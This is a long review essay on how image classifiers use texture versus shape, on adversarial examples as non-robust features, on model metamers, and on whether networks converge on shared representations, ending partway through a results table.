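"Shape" covers both the curve of an ear and the arrangement of a whole animal, and networks may handle one better than the other. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this on AlexNet and VGG-19 in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. In one experiment, they rearranged objects in a way that kept local features of the contour but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contour locally and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty recognizing the objects, but the networks failed.

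An earlier experiment in the same study gives less support to a general texture bias. Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples, and showed them to VGG-19. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 cases. The shape's label was more probable in the other 17, which included 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the animals. The network's first choice rarely matched either the shape or the texture, so these pictures seem to have been hard for it to classify.

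A more recent test avoids setting texture against shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it names both animals correctly. Both images contain the same patches, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. With nine categories, random guessing gets both right about once in 81 attempts.

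Training on restyled images raised networks' shape bias considerably but hardly changed their scores on this test. Much of the increase in shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues got from Stylized-ImageNet may therefore have come from a weaker response to texture rather than better recognition of whole objects. Some networks did very well, though. A transformer (a network that can compare any two patches of an image directly) trained to match images with captions scored 77.8%, while one of the same size scored 23.6% after ordinary supervised training. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, was also among the best. So Baker and colleagues' conclusion holds for the networks they tested but not for vision networks in general.

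### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test with conflict pictures was unfair to both networks and people. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image finds far more evidence of texture than of shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Baker and colleagues' results with silhouettes are consistent with the objection about backgrounds, since networks favoured texture only narrowly when it stayed inside the object.

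Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written names instead of icons.

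| Accuracy kept after disrupting | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure the basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape and much less on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training can greatly reduce their dependence on local shape.

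Some details make these figures less decisive. Most of the test photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and an answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Accepting the network's first choice regardless of confidence raises the 28% to 36%. Shuffling also creates artificial seams. When the researchers drew similar seams on intact photographs, performance fell less, so the seams explain only part of the effect.

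The first column is weak evidence of how much people use global shape. People probably did so well because a ninth of a photograph can contain a whole face. Baker and colleagues' contours had no such detail, and people's accuracy fell sharply on them.

### Preference and reliance

The conflict test measures which cue determines a network's answer when two cues indicate different categories, while suppression measures how much accuracy the network loses without one of them. A network's result on one test doesn't determine its result on the other. Suppose a network adds up points for each category, and in an ordinary cat photograph the shape gives "cat" three points, the texture gives it four, and no other category gets more than two. If the cat is given elephant skin, "elephant" wins by four points to three. If the texture is removed from the original photograph, "cat" still wins with three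 points to at most two. This network always classifies by texture in a conflict, yet it loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as texture, but each bottle has a local shape. Shuffling the pieces of an image doesn't cleanly separate texture from shape either. When an image 224 pixels wide is cut into a 6-by-6 grid, each piece is about 37 pixels across. The largest window that the BagNets used, 33 pixels wide, fits inside one piece at only about 2% of positions (5 × 5 of 37 × 37). Shuffling therefore breaks up coarse textures as well as object parts such as ears and wheels.

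The two kinds of damage may not have been equally severe. The smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail that Burgert and colleagues measured, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that such measures have no common scale. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score without making the object harder to recognise.

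They propose to compare alterations that do equal damage to the categories. From simple hand-designed measurements of each image they calculate J, the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread within them, and define

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

If an alteration halves J, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring the images, and disrupted shape by warping them smoothly instead of shuffling pieces. When the damage was equal, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so by this measure texture matters more than shape after all.

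The comparison between cues does have the weakness described in the reply, but the reply's own answer is uncertain. Blur also softens contours, more than Burgert and colleagues' filter does. The damage scale may also be unreliable, because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to 800 photographs using up to 512 measurements of each. With so many measurements, a scale can separate categories partly by accidental properties of those photographs, and an alteration can then look damaging just because it changes those properties.

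Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also questioned the conflict test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People's apparent preference for shape may therefore come partly from being unable to identify the texture. Kim and colleagues add that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

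Their own test shows each cue separately and measures how high the right label ranks among all the network's answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.77 on the conflict pictures but 0.49 on this test, almost exactly even. But the researchers chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and this balance may have contributed to the even result.

The contrast between small regions and whole objects has held up better than the claim of a strong, universal texture bias or the claim that texture hardly matters, neither of which now looks safe. BagNets, Baker and colleagues' rearranged objects and the anagrams all indicate that conventionally trained classifiers can rely heavily on local detail and depend less than people do on how it fits together.

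### Models trained with language

Models that learn from images and text behave more like people, but how closely they match depends on the test. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP was within three percentage points of people for every cue. On the conflict pictures, a larger version of CLIP has a shape bias of about 60%, far below the human 96%.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the conflict pictures to models that answer questions in words. When asked to choose from a list of objects, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Changing the instructions moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy, so both cues must have been available to it. People received neutral instructions, so a model's score under a single prompt is a weak basis for comparing it with them.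 These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to a classifier's training shifted its choices towards shape on a small set of conflict pictures. The effect of language is hard to isolate in caption-trained models, because they usually also see many more images, and DINOv2's success with the anagrams shows that a network can learn about whole objects without any text. Training a network to generate images may also shift its choices towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks, but that the choice varies greatly from one object to another, which an average score conceals.

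### Texture as a fact about photographs

How informative texture is depends on the images and the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images, using five datasets of each kind. Shuffling harmed classifiers of everyday photographs most. Removing colour harmed medical classifiers most, because colour helps to distinguish stained tissue and skin conditions, although chest X-rays have no colour. Texture mattered most in aerial images, where a category such as farmland or housing is a repeated pattern with no distinct outline.

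The architecture and basic training procedure were the same throughout, so the differences must come mainly from the datasets. The datasets differed in their categories as well as their images, so the images alone don't explain the results. A network that had to find individual tractors in the aerial pictures, for example, might depend much more on shape. Starting from ImageNet weights also made aerial classifiers less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than training from scratch did.

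The same variation exists within ImageNet. For 88% of its categories, shuffling reduced the network's accuracy more than smoothing did. The network relied unusually little on local shape for categories such as corn, zebra, guacamole, spider's web and stone wall. Using texture seems reasonable in these cases, since stripes are an excellent cue for recognizing zebras.

Texture thus predicts an object's category in photographs. The BagNets are the best evidence for this, because they identified photographs they had not trained on from patches too small to show an object's shape. They are weaker evidence about the objects themselves. A small patch may show an elephant's skin or the grass behind it, and the grass depends on where people photograph elephants. Hermann and colleagues cite work in which networks far outperformed people at classifying ImageNet photographs with the object removed. An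 independent check would use photographs of the same objects in many different places and measure how well patches of their surfaces alone identify them.

People also associate elephant skin with elephants, whereas they cannot see some other predictive patterns. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people recognised almost all the plain texture photographs but gave texture little weight when elephant skin appeared within a cat's outline. Someone who studied a classifier's texture features could therefore learn something correct about photographs of elephants and still be wrong about how people recognise them.

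Networks may rely on texture more than people do because they learn from different visual input. Hermann and colleagues point out that ImageNet's photographs mostly show well-lit scenes, while people see the same objects at dusk, in fog and under coloured light, where surface detail is less reliable. Their colour changes, blur and noise imitate some of this variation, and training with them made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. At 62%, it still relied on shape much less than people, who also see objects move, walk around them and pick them up.

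## Adversarial patterns and images that only a network finds alike

People can see an elephant's wrinkled skin even when they give it little weight, but networks also respond to patterns that people barely notice. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. For instance, the network may label a photograph of a dog "cat", while people still see a dog. Networks can also miss differences that are obvious to people. A photograph of a dog and a patch of what looks like static can produce almost the same activity inside a network. Such pairs are called model metamers.

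### Patterns too faint to notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit real regularities in photographs, which ordinary training rewards a network for using even when people can't see them. Many researchers had previously explained adversarial examples as side effects of overfitting or of the huge number of pixels in an image.

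A very faint pattern can still be informative. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Every cat photograph contains a fixed pattern that makes half the pixels lighter by 0.01 and the other half darker by 0.01, and every dog photograph contains its negative. Everything else makes each pixel vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 20 times as large. If we add up the pixels that the cat pattern lightens and subtract the ones it darkens, the pattern contributes +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, while the other variation has a standard deviation of only 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. The total therefore identifies the animal almost without error. But changing each pixel by 0.02 in the right direction turns +100 into −100, so a cat photograph would be classified as a dog. Real pixels are correlated, so these numbers are only illustrative.

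For two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that on average it points to the right label. It is robust if this still holds after the worst alteration δ from some permitted set of small ones:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The cat pattern is useful but non-robust.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. The procedure was as follows:

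1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
3. Adjust the pixels until the network labels the image "cat", keeping the total change below a small limit.
4. Give the altered image the label "cat", do the same for the rest of the training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

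To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version, the researchers chose each target class at random, so the visible object carried almost no information about the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
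| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network's accuracy was much higher than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, which means that ordinary cat photographs contain something like the alterations. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned to detect patterns that ordinary cat photographs don't contain, and would have done little better than guessing.

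The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible objects would learn to call dogs cats and then get ordinary dogs wrong. The 43.7% therefore probably understates how well the faint patterns predict the label.

The same idea may explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

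### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published comments on the experiment, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might include faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of a cat's ear. He estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random classes. This weakens the evidence from that version, but it poorly explains the results with a fixed rule, where the original object's robust features point to the wrong answer and are much stronger than any faint trace.

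Goh (2019) also questioned the definition in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that a network trained on the relabelled images could not have learned from such a feature, because the alterations would have changed only the useless part.

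In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered photographs that all had wrong labels, and it still generalised to the ordinary test set. He considers the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues a special case of learning from a network's errors. These errors can be informative, because a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has probably detected something catlike in the picture. In Wallace's training set, though, that resemblance was already in the photograph and may have been visible. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class before they altered the image, so only the alteration could connect the image to that class.

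Nakkiran (2019) made the most important qualification in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. This result is compatible with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which was only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues credit the comments with refining their understanding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. So the fact that an alteration fools a network does not by itself show that it reflects a regularity in photographs.

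"Imperceptible" may also be too strong a word for some adversarial patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance. But choosing between given labels can help people see a faint resemblance that nobody would notice unprompted, and many adversarial images are altered more than those in the relabelling experiment.

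### A single pixel that predicts the category

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added their own patterns to photographs, whereas Ilyas and colleagues looked for patterns already there. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the image's class, with slight variation, so images of aeroplanes always had a pixel of roughly the same colour in roughly the same place. They then trained a VGG network and a ResNet on these images.

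Both networks classified new images almost perfectly when each contained the pixel for its class. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the pixel, accuracy fell to near chance, although the ResNet's fell somewhat less. When they gave images the pixel for a different class, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks tended to choose the pixel's class. Both networks relied almost entirely on one pixel out of 50,176, even though they had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs.

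Salt-and-pepper noise had a similar effect. The researchers turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with a slightly different percentage for each class. People have trouble telling these noise levels apart, but the networks used them to classify the images.

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the first layer of a network with fixed Gabor filters modelled on the simple cells of V1. The network became less accurate overall, but it relied much less on the planted cues. This is plausible because each Gabor filter adds up many pixels, so one odd pixel barely changes its output. An ordinary first layer contains Gabor-like filters too, but it also contains filters that don't resemble anything in V1, and a planted cue can pass through those.

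### Regularities of photographs and accidents of a dataset

A planted pixel and a faint pattern in cat photographs are equivalent during training, because both predict the label. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish them either. If someone swapped the pixels in Malhotra and colleagues' images and changed the labels to match, a network trained on the altered images should do very well on test images that contain the pixel.

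CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, so any differences between classes that came from how its makers gathered and shrank the pictures would appear in both. The experiment is strong evidence that the faint patterns are regularities of CIFAR-10 and not quirks of one network. Whether they are regularities of photographs in general is still open. Agreement between architectures doesn't settle this, since they all learned from the same images.

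A better test would use new photographs of the same classes, taken by other people with other cameras and processed with other software. If a network trained only on the relabelled images still did well on these photographs, the faint patterns would be more than an accident of the dataset. Researchers could then use a data control to look for the source of the patterns. For example, they could vary compression and resizing independently of class, retrain the network, and see whether the patterns still help. Malhotra and colleagues could delete their cue because they had planted it, but researchers have to identify a natural cue before they can remove it.

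### How to make a model metamer

Adversarial examples show what a network is sensitive to, but not what it ignores. Suppose a unit adds the brightness of two pixels. It responds with 4 to the pairs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and if no other unit records the difference between the pixels, no later layer can recover it. Every useful recognition system has to ignore some differences, because it should recognize a dog from either side. The question is whether networks ignore the same differences as people.

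Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by showing people images that a network represents as the same. They first recorded the activity A that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

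where A′ is the activity that the new image produces. The network's weights stayed fixed. The method differs from feature visualisation in matching all the activity at a stage, and from texture synthesis with Gram matrices in preserving position. Once one stage matches, the later ones do too, because they receive the same input.

The match is never exact, so the researchers kept an image only if the network's activity for it was closer to the activity for the original than chance would explain, based on a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give both images the same label.

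The researchers asked whether people recognised the same kind of object in the metamer and the photograph, not whether they could tell the two images apart. People might notice differences that are irrelevant to naming objects, which a network trained only to name objects could reasonably ignore.

### What people and other networks recognised

Feather and colleagues started from 400 photographs in 16 categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by noise, and clicked one of 16 icons. The first experiment used five object classifiers with different architectures, and the second used five more trained on larger datasets.

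People recognised metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance, about 6%, at the last ones, although the networks still classified these images as accurately as the photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like static. People showed no reliable pattern in their wrong answers, so they do not seem to have been seeing some other object.

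Four self-supervised networks gave much the same result, so training with labels is not the cause. Texture bias is not the cause either, since metamers from networks trained on restyled images were just as hard to recognise. The researchers also made metamers of spoken words from two speech-recognition networks, and listeners similarly struggled to recognise those from late stages. Several of the vision networks were among the best predictors of brain activity at the time.

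Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers. Across 219 network stages, people tended to recognise a stage's metamers better when other networks did too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. If the photographs or the task required it to ignore these features, other networks trained on both should ignore them too.

One could object that each person's vision may have quirks of this kind. Nobody can compute metamers for a human brain, because that would require access to its connections and responses. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network's design or training greatly reduce the quirks, so a recognition system need not have them. A few clear failures are enough to reject the idea that a network ignores only what people ignore, because if it did, every one of its metamers would be recognisable. This holds even though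 the search finds only a few of a network's many metamers, and others might look more like photographs. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence, since a program that merely copied its input would pass.

One source of the quirks is that many networks shrink their maps by keeping only some of the positions. If a layer keeps every other value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, it gets 1, 1, the same as from a uniformly bright row. The next layer then receives the same input for stripes as for a plain surface, though people can see the difference. Smoothing the row first would give values of about 0.5 and preserve the difference. Feather and colleagues made a version of AlexNet that smooths before it shrinks, and people found its metamers from intermediate stages much easier to recognise. Metamers from its final stages were only a little easier to recognise.

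### Training for robustness

Engineers can make a network resist adversarial examples by including them in its training. At each step, a program searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for weights that minimise

E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the network's error and δ is limited to small changes.

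Feather and colleagues tested five vision networks trained in this way. People recognised the metamers from all five better than those from the ordinary networks, though late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have the same effect, so training on altered images is not enough by itself. Other networks also recognised the robust networks' metamers more easily, which suggests that this training removes some of a network's quirks.

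This improvement in human likeness came partly from the photographs and partly from adversarial training's rule that images differing by less than a certain amount should have the same label. Ilyas and colleagues describe the robustness as a prior that people impose on the network, because people choose what counts as a small change. The limit on δ is somewhat like JPEG's quantization table, in that both are crude facts about perception that engineers put in by hand.

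More robust networks do not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The AlexNet that smooths before shrinking was about as robust as a version with built-in Gabor filters and noisy responses, but its metamers were much easier to recognise. The Gabor filters therefore made the network more robust without giving it human-like invariances.

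In an earlier part of their study, Ilyas and colleagues had produced images close to metamers. They started from an unrelated photograph rather than noise and adjusted it until it caused the same activity near the end of a network as a training image did. When they used an adversarially trained network, a new network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images became fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network, the images still looked mostly like the photographs they had started from. A new network trained on these images nevertheless classified ordinary photographs well, but it had almost no robustness.

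This seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that networks rarely recognise each other's late-stage metamers. The results may differ because a network trained on thousands of such images can learn a weak pattern they share, while a network shown a single image has to recognise it with features it already has. The starting images also differed. An image that looks meaningless or mislabelled to people may therefore contain a regularity of its dataset.

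### Matching several networks at once

If much of what makes metamers unrecognisable is specific to one network, matching several networks at once should make them easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching between networks every few steps as they adjusted the image. With four ordinary convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers remained recognisable. The networks used as judges recognised about 42% of them on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

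Four ordinary transformers gave poor results in the same procedure, while four adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks produce more human-like metamers, but they measured this with other networks and image-quality formulas. The conclusion is plausible because Feather and colleagues found that human and network recognition are correlated, but a direct test would need human observers. Networks can fail to recognise an image that looks natural to people, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

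### Searches guided by human responses

All these methods find images that a network treats as alike and then test whether people agree. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) let people's answers guide the search. They began with a photograph and changed it in a direction taken from a network until people noticed.

To find the directions, they calculated Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, a middle and a late stage of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then used independent component analysis to find the main ways the matrices varied. Eight people looked at a fixed point while the original and the altered image appeared to one side of it, followed by a repeat of one of them, and said which image had been repeated. The change shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after one mistake. This procedure settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%,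 so the chance p of a single correct answer is about 71% (p² = 0.5).

Kamao and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations of that component across natural photographs. At 4 degrees from the point of gaze, the threshold was 50.7 for the early stage, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one. These units are hard to compare across stages because the components account for different shares of the variation, so the researchers also measured how far images with just-noticeable changes differed from the originals in contrast, structure and learned similarity. Images altered at the early stage differed most on every measure, so people tolerated larger changes there. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early stage is less well aligned with human vision than the later ones.

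This can be reconciled with Feather and colleagues' finding that people struggled to recognise metamers from late stages. An early stage discards little of the image, so people can easily recognise its metamers even if it emphasises different details from the ones they notice. Kamao and colleagues measured that emphasis. They also used a network that adversarial training had already made more human-like in its late stages.

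Viewing conditions may explain part of the result. The images were 4 degrees wide, and if they were 224 pixels across, the usual input size for this network, their finest stripes had 28 cycles per degree. People can't see stripes that fine clearly away from the point of gaze. The researchers note that the network's first filters are small and lack low frequencies, so early-stage changes would tend to affect such fine detail. Repeating the experiment with larger images, or with people looking directly at them, would show how much of the insensitivity comes from the eye.

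### Scenes that people remember as the same

Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, used the word "metamer" more loosely, for a new scene that a person takes to be one seen a few seconds earlier. An eye tracker recorded where 45 people looked in photographs. An image generator then built a new scene from features that the self-supervised network DINOv2 extracted at those places and from a blurred copy of the whole photograph. Five seconds after the original photograph disappeared, the viewer saw either the original or the new scene for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was the same as the first image.

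People accepted 29.4% of the generated scenes as the originals. A separate group accepted 27.7% of scenes built from random places instead of places the viewer had looked at, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, ten viewers accepted 54.5% of scenes built from both the blurred copy and the places people had looked at, 45.8% of those built from the blurred copy alone, and 8.4% of those built only from the places people had looked at. A coarse impression of the whole scene therefore mattered much more than accurate detail in a few places.

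Raina and colleagues' experiment tests their image generator as well as DINOv2. The generator had learned what photographs look like from a vast number of them, so it could fill in plausible detail wherever DINOv2's features left something out. Feather and colleagues deliberately gave their search no information about what photographs look like, because that would hide a network's failures.

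## Agreement among networks and with the brain

Networks rarely recognise each other's late-stage model metamers, but they agree closely in other ways. For example, they learn similar edge filters, and several contain high-low frequency detectors at about the same depth. If networks with different designs represent photographs in similar ways, and brains do too, the common cause may be the world the photographs show. This is the broadest argument for treating learned features as facts about the world, because it doesn't depend on describing any single feature correctly. The argument holds only if the agreement is real and nothing else the systems share could explain it.

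### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a network that learned from enough of them would recover the reality that produces both.

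In this literature, a representation is the list of numbers that a network produces for an input. Two networks' lists can differ in length and have no matching entries, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For each image i, let N₁(i) be the k images whose lists are closest to its own in the first network, and N₂(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average overlap:

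m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the photograph contributes 0.3. To compare a vision network with a language model, the researchers gave the vision network a picture from Wikipedia and the language model its caption, then checked whether the picture's neighbours matched the caption's.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested 78 vision models and grouped them by their performance on varied visual tasks. Models in the more capable groups agreed with each other more than those in the weaker groups. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, even when the language models had learned from text alone and the vision models from images alone. Among the vision models, CLIP, which is trained on images with captions, agreed most with language models, but further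 training on ImageNet labels reduced that agreement.

The score for vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This is far above the 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours among about 1,000 images, but it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten agree. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world made of discrete events. Each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner, which trains by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time, does best when the similarity of their representations equals, up to a constant,

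K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Suppose rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments, and occur together in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 1%, so K, the log of the ratio, is log 5. Replacing every event with its picture, or with its sentence, only relabels the events, so their probabilities stay the same. A learner that sees only pictures would therefore arrive at the same table of similarities as one that reads only sentences.

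Real observations, however, are incomplete. A photograph doesn't show the back of an object, and a caption leaves out most of the scene. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two sources share limits how much agreement can rise. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions gave higher agreement scores.

A second problem is that people choose what to photograph and write down. Birthday cakes and candles appear together in photographs and sentences partly because people record parties. Two networks could therefore agree because both have learned what people find worth recording, which is a different fact about the world from the one the hypothesis describes. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that AI researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which may also produce convergence.

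Distances between colours, calculated from how often the colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images, roughly matched how similar or different people perceive the colours to be. Distances derived from language models did too, which is less surprising because people who see colour wrote the text. The image result is better evidence about photographs, although human colour vision also shaped the design of the cameras.

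### How much agreement remains after calibration

Some of the reported convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores on common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

One cause is width, the number of features in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the whole table of similarities between images in one network with the table in the other. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for independent random features, the quantity at the heart of such measures has an expected value of

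d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

instead of zero, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of features and n is the number of images. If both networks have d features of equal variance, this puts the raw CKA score near d/(d + n). With 1,000 images, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 with 100 features each and 0.5 with 1,000 each. The overlap of nearest neighbours has a much smaller baseline, k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

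Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper pair has sixteen times as many chances to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They scramble which image in one network corresponds to which image in the other, recompute the score many times, and take a high value τ from the results as the threshold. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

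max[0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)],

where s is the original score. When the original score is the best match among many layers, they shuffle and search all the layers again each time, so the threshold includes the effect of the search.

After calibration, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole tables. Agreement between vision and language models on nearest neighbours remained significant, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on which things are near which. This fits Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that, for similarity of meaning, networks separated neighbouring categories well but matched people poorly on how broad categories relate.

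Shuffling rules out chance, but it doesn't identify the cause of the remaining agreement. Two networks that both responded only to overall brightness would pass the test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests judging representations by the tasks they support. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that representations could not converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer this second objection by rewording their claim. The concern about spurious correlations is harder to answer, since a correlation can be real in a dataset and still be an accident of how people collected the data.

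### Dimensions shared by networks and people

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for the parts of a network's representation that other networks share, instead of giving each pair of networks a single score. They took the principal components of each layer's responses, more than 200,000 in all, and called them dimensions. For each dimension, they measured how well a weighted sum of another network's features predicted its value for new images. They defined the dimension's universality as the median correlation between predicted and actual values across the other networks.

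They then predicted the same dimensions from human brain activity. Eight people had viewed 872 photographs in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They defined a dimension's brain similarity as the correlation between its actual values and those predicted from activity in a person's visual cortex, averaged across the eight people.

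| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on ImageNet | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

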